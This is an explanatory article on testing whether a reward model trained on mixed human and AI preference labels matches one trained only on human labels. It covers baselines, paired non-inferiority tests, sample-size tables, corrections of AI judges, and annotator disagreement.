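# How to tell whether a reward model trained on mixed human and AI labels matches a human-trained one

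## Mixed-label reward models and what it means to match a human-trained one

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score meant to reflect how much people would like that answer. Developers train reward models because a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read, and a reward model can score them all. The language model that the scores train or steer is called the policy, and it tends to pick up errors in the scores.

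The scores rest on human comparisons, which cost money. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that having a person compare two summaries of a text cost about $0.67 at 2023 prices, while having a language model do it cost about $0.06. So developers often have a language model, the AI judge, do most of the labelling and pay people to do the rest. A reward model trained on this blend is a mixed-label reward model. Whether it is as good as one trained only on human labels depends on which human-trained model it is compared with and on what "as good" means.

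### From preference pairs to scores

Annotators usually read a prompt with two answers and say which is better, because comparing two texts is much easier than writing an ideal one. They rarely score answers individually. The record of their choice is called a preference pair, and it doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check recent sources, and the user preferred this second answer.

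To get scores out of such choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Training runs this backwards. The network starts with arbitrary scores, and for every labelled pair the training procedure computes the loss

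−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

then adjusts the network so that the average loss falls. If the preferred answer already leads by 1, the pair contributes a loss of about 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is about 1.31. The network itself is usually an existing language model with its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, swapped for a layer that outputs a single number.

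Two features of this set-up matter for everything that follows. Only differences between scores enter the loss, as Liu and colleagues point out, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. It is therefore pointless to compare two reward models by their raw scores; one has to compare the choices they make, or the gaps they leave between answers. ("The reward model prefers A" is shorthand for "it gives A the higher score".)

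The size of those gaps also depends on how consistent the labels are. If nine people in ten prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap is log 9, about 2.2. If 40% of all labels are then flipped at random, A wins only 58% of them and the best-fitting gap shrinks to about 0.3. A still comes out ahead, given enough data. Random label errors like these shrink the gap, but systematic label errors, which follow a feature of the answer, can reverse it. If an AI judge favours longer answers and B is the longer one, the labels can put B ahead, and more labels from the same judge will only make the wrong order more certain.

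### How the scores reach the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which needs no further training. The policy produces n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The gaps between scores don't affect the choice.

In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy itself. The procedure raises the average score of the policy's answers but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a starting model, usually the policy before this stage of training:

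average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions over answers are, and τ sets how strongly the objective penalises that distance. The best-known algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which moves the policy in small, restricted steps. In theory, the objective has an exact solution, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/τ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The size of the gap between two scores therefore affects the policy. With τ = 1, the earlier example's gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of A over B by nine, while the shrunken gap of 0.3 multiplies them by about 1.4. Two reward models that rank every answer alike would give the same best-of-n results but could still yield different policies under PPO.

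Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts that solution to express the scores in terms of the ideal policy. Each score equals τ times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the starting model's, plus a term that is the same for all answers to the prompt and so cancels in any comparison. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss removes the need for a separate reward model, so the policy can learn directly from preference pairs.

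A reward model can still supply those pairs. The developer samples new answers, has the reward model pick the better of each two, and runs DPO on the result. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of data selection as one of the main uses of reward models, along with policy training and ranking several outputs. The DPO training data records which answer in each pair scored higher, but not by how much.

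### Ways of combining human and AI labels

To get an AI label, researchers show a language model two answers and ask it to choose one. Lee and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning first, then used the probabilities it assigned to the replies "1" and "2" as a soft label, such as 0.6 and 0.4. They ran each pair twice with the order swapped and averaged the results, because the order alone could change the choice. The largest of their three judge models chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%.

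The simplest way to use AI labels is to pool them with the human ones and train on all of them alike. In *West-of-N* (2024), a model trained on human-labelled pairs labels more pairs, and a second reward model is trained on both sets. Pooling relies on the strong assumption that an AI label is worth as much as a human one. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, using data from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They trained one reward model on 45,000 human labels, one on 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and one on both sets together. On held-out human choices for expert-level prompts, the pooled model had a lower Bradley-Terry loss than the model trained on AI labels, but no lower than the model trained on human labels.

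The result changed when they gave each training example its own weight and tuned the weights so that the resulting model did well on a separate set of 3,000 human-labelled expert pairs. The weighted mixture performed best of all, ahead of the human labels alone. Gemini's labels agreed with the human ones on 68% of pairs across the whole dataset, so there were clearly some labels to down-weight.

Another approach splits the labels by subject. Zhong and colleagues describe how Anthropic's researchers trained a reward model on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness in their 2022 work on Constitutional AI. This spares people from reading the nastiest material, but it makes the result harder to check. None of the human labels cover harmlessness, so they can't be used to find where the AI labels are wrong.

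The third approach uses the human subset to correct the AI labels. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that mixing a few human labels into many AI ones does not in general remove the judge's bias. They have the AI judge label the human-labelled pairs too, so that those pairs carry both verdicts, and then train on

average loss on the AI labels − average over the doubly labelled pairs of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label).

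If the AI judge overrates length, a reward model that also favours long answers gets a misleadingly low loss on the AI labels. On the doubly labelled pairs, that model has a lower loss against the AI labels than against the human ones, so the bracket is negative, and subtracting it corrects the bias. When the human-labelled answers came from a different model than the rest, an extra weight on each pair adjusts for the difference.

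A small human set gives a noisy estimate of the bias. In the error bound that Xia and colleagues prove, the human set's contribution grows with the square root of the judge-human disagreement rate divided by the number of human labels, so correction takes few human labels when the judge was already nearly right. They apply the method to DPO, where the loss acts on the policy directly, but the DPO loss is a Bradley-Terry loss, so the same subtraction would work for a reward model. *DeDPO* (2026) applies the idea to image generators, with labels from a vision-language model or from the generator being trained.

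### Three models to compare with

Suppose a developer trains a mixed-label reward model on 100,000 preference pairs, 10,000 with human labels and 90,000 with AI labels. There are three obvious models to compare it with.

The AI-only model is trained only on AI labels, so if the mixed-label model beats it, the human labels added something. If the two merely tie, the money spent on human labels brought no measurable improvement. This is the easiest of the three baselines to beat, and beating it doesn't show whether the AI labels helped. In the unweighted experiment of Driss and colleagues, the mixture did beat the AI-only model, and a developer who made only that comparison would have called it a success. There is some reason to expect AI labels alone to fall short. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) found in *Generative Reward Models* that language models judging without training for the task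 trailed Bradley-Terry reward models by 9 to 36% on material like the reward models' training data.

The small human-only model is trained on only the 10,000 human-labelled pairs. The mixed-label model has to beat it to show that the AI labels helped; otherwise the developer could have thrown them away. The small model costs very little to train because its labels are already paid for, so studies have little excuse for leaving it out. However, this comparison doesn't show how much was lost by not having people label the other 90,000 pairs.

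Testing whether a mixed-label reward model matches a human-trained one requires a reference model that uses the same network and is trained on the same 100,000 pairs, all labeled by people. If the mixed-label model scores the same as this reference, AI labels have replaced 90,000 human labels with no loss on the measure used. The mixed-label model could also score higher if the AI judge's labels are more consistent than the annotators', though disagreement among annotators also limits how well any model can score against their labels.

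By Lee and colleagues' figures, labels for the mixture cost about $12,000 and labels for the human-trained reference cost about $67,000. A developer who pays for the reference no longer saves money by using the mixture, so developers outside research mostly don't train a reference.

Researchers get around this by starting with a dataset that people have already labelled in full. They hide or replace most of the human labels, train the mixed-label model on the result, and train the reference model on the full set. Xia and colleagues did this for writing positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels, restored the true label on a random fifth of the pairs, and trained three policies with DPO. The policy trained by simple pooling produced reviews that scored as more positive than the starting model's on 83.92% of prompts, compared with 93.30% for the corrected mixture and 96.14% for the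 policy trained on all the true labels. The correction closed about three quarters of the gap between pooling and the reference.

That's encouraging, but parts of the set-up made a good result easier to get. The "true" labels came from another language model, GPT-4o mini, and the errors were random flips, whereas a real judge's mistakes tend to have a pattern. The experiment also can't show that the corrupted labels were worth including, because no policy was trained on the true fifth alone. Driss and colleagues did compare their mixture with the small human-only model, as well as the AI-only one, but that comparison left out a model trained on human labels for all 155,000 pairs, although they had the labels.

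### Three meanings of a match

Even when the right human-trained model is used for comparison, "match" can mean that the two reward models choose the same answers, that they are equally accurate (they agree equally often with held-out human labels), or that they produce equally good policies.

A small example shows how the first two differ. Suppose we have 100 test pairs with human labels, and we count how often the human-trained reference and the mixed-label model each pick the answer the human picked.

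| | Mixed-label model right | Mixed-label model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference right** | 55 | 15 |
| **Reference wrong** | 15 | 15 |

Each model is right on 70 of the 100 pairs, so their accuracy is identical, yet they choose different answers on 30 pairs. The difference in accuracy depends only on how these discordant pairs divide, and here each model is right on 15 of them. Two models with 70% accuracy could differ on as many as 60 pairs or on none, so accuracy alone can't show how often they agree.

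Whether the 30 pairs matter depends on what they have in common. Suppose the 15 errors that only the reference makes show no pattern, but in all 15 that only the mixed-label model makes, it prefers the longer, worse answer. Optimising against the mixed-label model with best-of-n or PPO would then produce longer answers. Reward scores can keep rising while quality stalls or falls, a problem known as over-optimisation.

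Reward models can also differ in accuracy yet produce policies that perform about equally well. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, a reward model trained on human labels agreed with 79.3% of held-out human choices, and one trained on AI labels agreed with 74.2%. When human raters compared summaries from the two resulting policies, they preferred each about half the time, though this result is also compatible with a small real difference in either direction.

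The three kinds of match also need different evidence. Counting discordant pairs requires the reference but no new labels, because it only compares the two models' choices. Measuring accuracy requires held-out human labels. A developer can collect a modest number of these even when training the reference isn't feasible, but without the reference there is nothing to compare the result with. Developers usually want equally good policies, and showing that takes two full training runs and then people or a judge to compare the answers. The result applies only to the way the scores were used. Two reward models that tie under best-of-4, where the policy stays close to its starting point, may produce policies of different quality after a long run of PPO.

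## Agreement with held-out human labels, and how many labels it takes

The simplest check on a reward model's accuracy is its agreement with human labels on held-out pairs, which it has never seen. Agreement is the share of these pairs on which the model gives the higher score to the answer the human annotator preferred. Random guessing would average 50%, and 100% should not be expected because annotators disagree with one another. Lee and colleagues reported agreement of 79.3% and 74.2% for their two summarisation reward models.

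Agreement measures only which response in a pair scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 3. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gap, and so does the average Bradley-Terry loss on the held-out pairs. Doubling all of a model's scores changes the loss but not the agreement, so it makes sense to report both.

### What "held out" has to mean

A reward model can memorise the pairs it trains on, so its agreement with those labels is a poor guide to its agreement on new ones. Removing the test pairs from the training set isn't always enough, because preference datasets often contain several answer pairs for one prompt, and learning which answer people preferred in one pair helps the model predict the others. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), which corrects AI judges with human labels, avoids this by keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same part of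 the data. AI labels for the test pairs also need to be kept out of training. Otherwise the mixed-label model can memorise them, and its agreement score then mostly reflects how well the AI judge agrees with people.

Developers also use human labels to set up the AI judge. They may try several prompts and keep the one that matches people best, or fit a correction to the judge's scores. The judge will then match those labels better than it matches new ones, so an error rate estimated from the same labels will be too low.

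Model selection can also bias the comparison toward the mixed-label model, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of that model with different weights on the AI labels, and any two versions choose different answers on 15% of pairs. On a test set of 500 pairs, the highest-scoring version will look about 2.3 points better than it really is, on average, through luck alone. Developers usually train the human-trained reference only once, so only the mixed-label model's score is inflated this way.

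The remedy is to tune on a separate set of human labels, such as the 3,000 expert pairs that Driss and colleagues set aside for their weights. When labels are few, this takes a large share of them away from training. If the earlier developer with 10,000 human labels uses 1,000 for tuning and 2,300 for the final test (a number explained below), only 6,700 remain for training, which makes the mixed-label model worse.

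Cross-validation lets the developer use every human label for testing. The developer splits the labels by prompt into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. This requires training five models, each on only four fifths of the human labels. The result measures the training recipe rather than the final model. Any tuning has to be redone within each round, or the test labels will leak into training.

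### How precise one agreement score is

If a reward model agrees with people on 65% of 500 test pairs, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 500) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, so it runs from about 61% to 69%. Halving it would take 2,000 pairs.

This would be a serious obstacle if it were the right way to compare two models. It isn't, because both models can face the same pairs, and they will usually succeed and fail on many of the same ones. Give each pair a score D of +1 if only the mixed-label model is right, −1 if only the reference is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of D is the difference in agreement, Δ. With d for the share of discordant pairs, the standard error of Δ over n pairs is

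√((d − Δ²) / n),

which is close to √(d / n) when the models are nearly equal. The difficulty of the test doesn't enter into it, only how often the models part ways.

Suppose the two models disagree on 75 of 500 pairs (15%), with the reference right on 42 and the mixed-label model right on 33. The mixed-label model is then 1.8 points behind, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Testing each model on a separate set of 500 pairs would have given a standard error of 3.0 points. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired calculation typically cut the number of items needed by a factor of 2.15.

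### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

The standard test for paired data like these is McNemar's test, which checks whether the discordant pairs split more unevenly than chance would explain. Chance could easily produce a split of 42 to 33 (p is about 0.3), so the developer could report that the two models don't differ significantly. Readers would probably conclude that the AI labels did no harm.

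The data don't show that the models match. The 90% interval for Δ runs from −4.6 to +1.0 points, so the mixed-label model could well be 4 points worse. A smaller test would have made a significant difference even harder to find, and with 20 pairs almost any two reward models would appear to match. As *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* puts it, a non-significant p-value indicates an absence of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none.

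*Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers mistakenly claimed equivalence because an ordinary significance test had found no difference. Only 23% of the reports used a suitable test with a margin set in advance. AI developers seem to do no better. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a cheaper low-precision copy, performs as well as the original. None had a numerical margin declared beforehand.

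A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the developer. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the difference is zero. A non-inferiority test, as *Bayes factors for superiority, non-inferiority, and equivalence designs* sets out, starts from the assumption that the new treatment falls short by the whole margin. The developer picks a margin m before the test, calculates

Δ − 1.645 × standard error,

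and claims non-inferiority at the one-sided 5% level only if the result is above −m. In the example this gives −4.6 points, which is nowhere near good enough for a margin of 2.

A mixed-label model can also be significantly worse than the human-trained one and still be non-inferior. If it were 0.8 points behind on 20,000 pairs, with the same 15% discordance, the shortfall would be clearly greater than zero and clearly less than 2 points. A developer who had declared a 2-point margin could accept the AI labels and report the small loss.

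### How many test pairs that takes

Suppose the two models really are equally accurate and the developer wants an 80% chance of passing the test. The number of pairs needed is then

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²,

where 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.842 from the 80% chance. With d = 0.15 and m = 0.02, n is 6.18 × 0.15 / 0.0004, or about 2,300. With only 500 pairs, two equally good models would pass just 31% of the time. The table gives the requirement for other cases.

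| Share of discordant pairs | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,500 | 250 |
| 15% | 9,300 | 2,300 | 370 |
| 30% | 18,500 | 4,600 | 740 |

These pair counts are minimums. If the mixed-label model is really 1 point worse, which a 2-point margin allows, only 1 point of room is left, and the required number of pairs rises from 2,300 to 9,300. Random noise in the human labels makes it easier for a worse model to pass, because it pulls Δ towards zero. Singh applies the same formula to two-sided equivalence, the claim that neither model is better by more than the margin. The formula gives too few pairs for that claim, because both one-sided tests have to pass, and two equal models would pass both only about 60% of the time. The two-sided claim needs about 3,200 pairs in this example.

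Counting discordant pairs takes no human labels, so the developer can measure d before paying for a test. Singh did a similar count for 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found a median of 12%. Reward models trained on different labels could easily differ more, because a compressed model is a copy of its original.

Concordant pairs add nothing to Δ, whatever their human labels are, so the developer can save money by running both models on 2,300 pairs and paying people to label only the 350 or so on which the models differ. At Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 a label, that costs roughly $230 instead of $1,500. However, these labels measure only the difference between the two models, not either model's agreement score, and a third model would need its own discordant pairs labelled. This method also requires a trained reference model.

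Kotawala points out two ways to get the sample size badly wrong. The first is to take the figure from some common power calculators, including G*Power, and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the models to adjust for pairing. In Kotawala's example, with models at 65% and 60%, this gives 515 items when the right answer is 1,028. The second is to use the formulas, which assume independent test items, when the items are related. When Kotawala grouped the questions of a knowledge benchmark by their 14 subjects, the number of neighbouring models that the benchmark couldn't properly separate rose from four out of nine to six. A preference test set with ten answer pairs per prompt is likely to have the same problem.

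The choice of margin matters more than any of this arithmetic, and anyone who chooses it after seeing the interval can pick one that gives the answer they want. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as maths tutors, compared two set-ups that differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +6.2. They count as equivalent with a margin of 10 points, but not with a margin of 5.

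For mixed-label models, the non-inferiority margin has to be clearly smaller than the gap between the small human-only model and the reference. If that gap is only 1 point, a margin of 2 points would let the small human-only model pass too, given enough test pairs, so passing would not show that the AI labels helped. The mixed-label model also has to beat the small human-only model, which calls for an ordinary significance test rather than a non-inferiority test.

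### Correcting a large AI-judged test with a few human labels

An AI judge can label tens of thousands of extra test pairs for very little. Treating its verdicts as human labels would only measure agreement with the judge. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge's verdicts but corrects them with a small human-labelled sample. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), many researchers now apply it to AI evaluation. For a single reward model,

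corrected agreement = agreement with the judge on the large set + (agreement with people − agreement with the judge) on the small set.

Suppose the reward model agrees with the AI judge on 72% of 20,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs that have both human and AI labels, it agrees with the judge on 73% and with people on 65%. The corrected estimate of its agreement with people is 72 + (65 − 73) = 64%. Xia and colleagues use the same subtraction in their training loss.

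The judge's bias cancels out on average, however bad the judge is, provided the small set is a random draw from the same pool of pairs. What a bad judge costs is precision, and the loss can be large enough to make the exercise pointless. To see this for the difference between two models, let J be the score that a pair would get if the judge's verdict replaced the human label. Then

corrected Δ = average of J on the large set + average of (D − J) on the small set.

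D and J are both 0 on concordant pairs. On a discordant pair, D − J is 0 if the judge and the human agree and +2 or −2 if they don't, so its square is 4. If they agree on a share a of the discordant pairs, the variance of D − J is about 4(1 − a)d. Without the judge, the developer would use D alone, whose variance is about d. The correction therefore helps only if 4(1 − a) is less than 1, so a must be above 75%. This threshold assumes a judged set so large that it adds no noise of its own, and a smaller set would raise it.

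A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's scores by a weight w:

corrected Δ = w × average of J on the large set + average of (D − wJ) on the small set.

With w = 1 this is the plain correction, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. The variance per human label is about (1 − 2w(2a − 1) + w²)d. It is smallest at w = 2a − 1, where it equals (1 − (2a − 1)²)d. The best weight is therefore 0.5 for a judge that agrees with people on 75% of the discordant pairs, and 0 for a judge at chance. The table shows how many human labels each method needs, as a percentage of the number needed without a judge.

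| Judge and humans agree on | Plain correction | Tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of discordant pairs | 160% | 96% |
| 68% | 128% | 87% |
| 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 85% | 60% | 51% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% |

These savings are modest at the agreement rates that judges reach on chat data. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with Arena users on 68% of pairs in Driss and colleagues' data. At that rate, the plain correction would do harm, and the tuned weight would reduce the number of pairs needed from 2,300 to about 2,000. Even this is probably optimistic, because pairs on which two reward models differ are likely to be harder than average, and the judge is likely to do worse on them.

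A further problem arises if the judge that scores the test also labelled the training data. The mixed-label model learned from that judge, so the judge will tend to agree with it on discordant pairs. In the extreme case, J is +1 on every discordant pair. The correction still removes the bias, but J gives no information about which model is right on a given pair, so the gain disappears. A developer who wants to save human labels this way should use a different judge for the test.

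Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, found much the same pattern on real annotations. They used three language models to classify social-science texts, corrected the results with 300 to 500 human annotations per dataset, and measured the error of the regression coefficients estimated from the labels. With yes-or-no labels, the plain correction did worse than the human annotations alone for all three language models on two of the three datasets. Replacing those labels with the model's probabilities lowered the plain correction's error by 3 to 21%. A learned correction, which fits a small model to predict the human label from the AI output, had lower error than human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For preference pairs, the equivalent would be to use the judge's probability that A is better, as Lee and colleagues did for their soft training labels.

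None of this makes a comparison precise when there are very few human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests several corrections on Arena votes between pairs of chatbots, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and uses a random 10% of them as the human-labelled part. Those fewer than 50 labels per pair could, by themselves, estimate a share near one half to within about 12 points either way at the 90% level. A judge good enough to halve the number of labels required would reduce that margin to about 8 points.

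### Improving the judge with a few human labels

A developer can also use human labels to make the judge agree with people more often. Raising agreement on discordant pairs from 68% to 73% would increase the tuned weight's saving from 13% to 21%, and would also improve the training labels. Recent results vary widely on how many human labels this takes.

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) left the judge unchanged and trained a 41-parameter classifier on its internal activations. Averaged over six judges and four benchmarks, the judges' own verdicts were right 56.8% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging raised this to 60.0%, and a prompt that warned against length and position bias raised it to 61.7%. The classifier reached 68.2% with 256 human labels.

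Nearly all of that gain came from two benchmarks where answer length strongly predicts the label. On the Arena data, the closest to ordinary user preferences, the gain over the simpler fixes was about zero. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest checking for this by training a simple classifier on answer lengths alone and testing how well it predicts the human labels. Across their eight benchmarks, the internal classifier became worthwhile once length alone predicted about 75% of labels. On Arena, length predicted 59%. Asking the judge twice with the order swapped needs no human labels, and on Arena it achieved most of the possible gain.

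They also tried a larger budget of 3,349 labels on a judge with 24 billion parameters. On 590 untouched pairs, the classifier was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the plain judge and 65.9% for the same judge after full fine-tuning. They didn't tune the fine-tuning recipe, so the last figure may understate how well full fine-tuning can do. The classifier's paired gain was 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.3. The width of that interval implies that the two readings differed on roughly 17% of the pairs, close to the 15% in the worked example. With several hundred pairs, then, you can confirm a gain of 5 points but can't rule out a loss of 2.

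*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* feeds a calibration procedure the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers in each pair differ. The procedure finds groups of pairs where the confidence is systematically wrong and adjusts it. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average over five datasets, and from 63% to 68% on Arena votes. Each Arena round used four fifths of the 53,800 human-labelled pairs for calibration, and a developer with that many labels could train the reward model on them instead. On the smallest dataset, with 709 pairs, the method only matched the best simpler fix.

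A small number of human labels is most useful when the question is narrow. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ranks whole chatbots rather than trying to get individual pairs right. It corrects the verdicts of 21 AI judges for position bias, then uses human comparisons to fit the judges' shared ranking to human preferences. Ranking 20 chatbots from human votes alone means estimating 19 separate numbers. If the judges' consensus has the right shape, one number is enough, and the expected error from estimating it is 19 times smaller. In tests against a separate set of human votes, the method ranked the chatbots well with fewer than 800 human comparisons. Below that number, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit sometimes failed. It fails, for instance, when a chatbot has won every comparison in the sample, because its best-fitting score is then infinite.

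But if the judges' consensus is wrong, collecting more human votes doesn't reduce its error, while the error of the human-only ranking keeps shrinking. Cai and colleagues therefore use the data to set how much weight the judges get. Their method is better suited to comparing a handful of trained policies than to comparing two reward models pair by pair, because it doesn't identify which answers either reward model gets wrong.

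### Training runs and the answers that matter

The calculations so far treat the two reward models as fixed, but a developer who asks whether AI labels can replace human ones wants to compare two training recipes. The same recipe gives a different model each time, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained independently on the same preference data. Their scores for the same answer varied widely, and so did the gap between their scores for the preferred and rejected answers, so the models differed by more than a constant added to every score.

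If each recipe's agreement varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing a single run of each adds a standard error of 1.4 points, which more test pairs can't reduce. With 2,300 pairs, the total standard error doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, and a test with a 2-point margin has almost no chance of showing a match. Five runs of each recipe would reduce the added standard error to about 0.6. Singh reports a similar problem in model compression, where changing only the random sample of text used to set up two compression methods reversed which one looked better in five of eight comparisons.

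Training the reference model more than once on the same human labels also shows how often two such models rank a pair differently. That rate is the baseline for judging the mixed-label model. If the mixed-label model differs from the reference on 15% of pairs and two reference runs differ from each other on 14%, the AI labels can account for little of the difference.

Even a well-powered test only covers the kind of pairs in the test set. Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, with answers from the same older models. During training the policy writes new answers, and the highest-scoring ones matter most because the policy moves towards them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on held-out data like their training data, and found that they diverged on other data. Two reward models that started from separately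 pretrained language models picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. The disagreement grew as the policy trained.

So a mixed-label model could match the reference on the usual test set and still differ from it on the answers that the policy will learn from. The remedy is to sample several answers to each prompt from the policy and ask people to compare the two reward models' top choices wherever they differ. This needs fresh human labels, since no existing dataset contains those answers. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers the case in which people haven't judged a new model's answers at all. It uses comparisons of older models by both people and AI judges to estimate how far each judge's verdicts differ from human ones for answers of a given length or format. It then takes those differences into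 account when the judges compare the new model. This method works only if the judges go wrong on new answers in the same ways as on old ones. That assumption is less safe for answers that a policy has learned to write for a high reward score, especially if the same judge labelled the reward model's training data.

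## When human annotators disagree with one another

The calculations so far have counted a reward model as wrong whenever it contradicts the human label, but a second annotator would also contradict many of those labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites a summarisation study in which people agreed with the collected preferences 76% of the time, and a figure of 73% for agreement between annotators on answers to general instructions. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) gives 60 to 75% as the usual range and reports 74% agreement between pairs of annotators on a mostly Chinese dataset. Guessing would give 50%, so 74% is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

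### Why annotators disagree

Annotators may disagree because they are careless, because the two answers are almost equally good, or because they want different things. You can't tell which from the agreement rate alone. Suppose two annotators agree on 74.5% of pairs. This could happen if everyone has the same preferences but each annotator independently picks at random on 30% of the pairs. Both then pay attention on 49% of pairs, where they always agree, and they agree half the time on the other 51%. It could also happen if everyone pays attention but 15% of people prefer the less popular answer on each pair, since 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. The rate would be the same if 49% of the pairs had an obvious winner and the other 51% were toss-ups for everybody.

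When annotators disagree because two answers are about equally good, a reward model should ignore the disagreement, and picking the "wrong" answer does little harm. Disagreements that come from differences of taste contain information about users, which a single score per answer can't represent.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, attribute most disagreement to taste. They used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Not counting cases where everyone had only a slight preference or none, annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was a factor in 38% and 44% of the sampled pairs, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in an answer, which one annotator may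 notice and another miss, were a factor in 14% and 24%.

The researchers conclude that annotator error explains only a minority of disagreements. Their method can't really establish that, because they inferred the causes from the answers rather than from the annotators. Two answers usually differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any disagreement, even one caused by a tired annotator clicking at random.

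There is also evidence that how annotators are asked to compare answers affects how often they agree. Quan split 200 pairs of creative-writing answers into two groups. Three annotators ranked the first group directly. For the second, they scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, before giving an overall preference. Overall agreement was higher in the second group. Some of that gain may come from everyone following the same checklist, which would make the labels more alike without necessarily bringing them closer to what users want.

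### What noisy test labels do to a comparison

Call the answer that most of a large, attentive panel would choose the panel's settled preference. Suppose a single human label matches it with probability q, and that the label's errors are independent of the reward model's errors. If a is the model's true accuracy, meaning how often it picks the settled preference, the model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

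observed agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With q = 0.85, a model that is right 90% of the time shows 78% agreement, and a model that is right 80% of the time shows 71%. A perfect model would show only 85%. Rearranging the formula gives

observed agreement − ½ = (2q − 1)(a − ½),

so the noise shrinks every difference between two models by the factor 2q − 1, here 0.7. The true gap of 10 points looks like 7.

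If every annotator has the same q on every pair, q can be calculated from how often two annotators agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate A equals q² + (1 − q)², which gives q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. For the rates of 73% and 76%, q is about 0.84 and 0.86. *TripScore* (2025), which trains models to plan journeys, has a version of this formula for any number of answer options. Its annotators chose among three options and agreed with one another on 71.7% of items. Its model agreed with them on 60.3%, and the model's estimated accuracy after correcting for annotator error is 68.9%.

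Label noise increases the number of pairs a non-inferiority test needs. A margin of 2 points in true accuracy becomes 1.4 points in observed agreement, so with 15% discordant pairs, the test needs about 4,700 pairs instead of the 2,300 or so it needs with perfect labels. A developer who applies the 2-point margin to observed agreement would be accepting a true shortfall of almost 3 points.

Even 4,700 pairs is probably too few, because people are also likely to find the discordant pairs hard. If q is 0.7 on those pairs, the factor falls to 0.4 and the test requires about 14,500 pairs.

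### One label per pair or several

A developer could reduce the noise by paying several people to label each pair and taking the majority. With q = 0.85 and independent errors, the majority of five labels matches the settled preference 97% of the time. The table shows how this affects the 2-point test.

| Labels per pair | Majority label is right | Pairs needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
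| 1 | 85% | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| 3 | 94% | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 97% | 2,600 | 13,000 |

Collecting five labels per pair nearly halves the number of pairs needed but almost triples the number of labels. New prompts and answers cost very little to generate, so when comparing two models it is better to spend the money on more pairs with one label each. The proportions are the same if people label only the pairs on which the two models disagree, which takes about 700 labels with one annotator per pair and about 1,950 with five.

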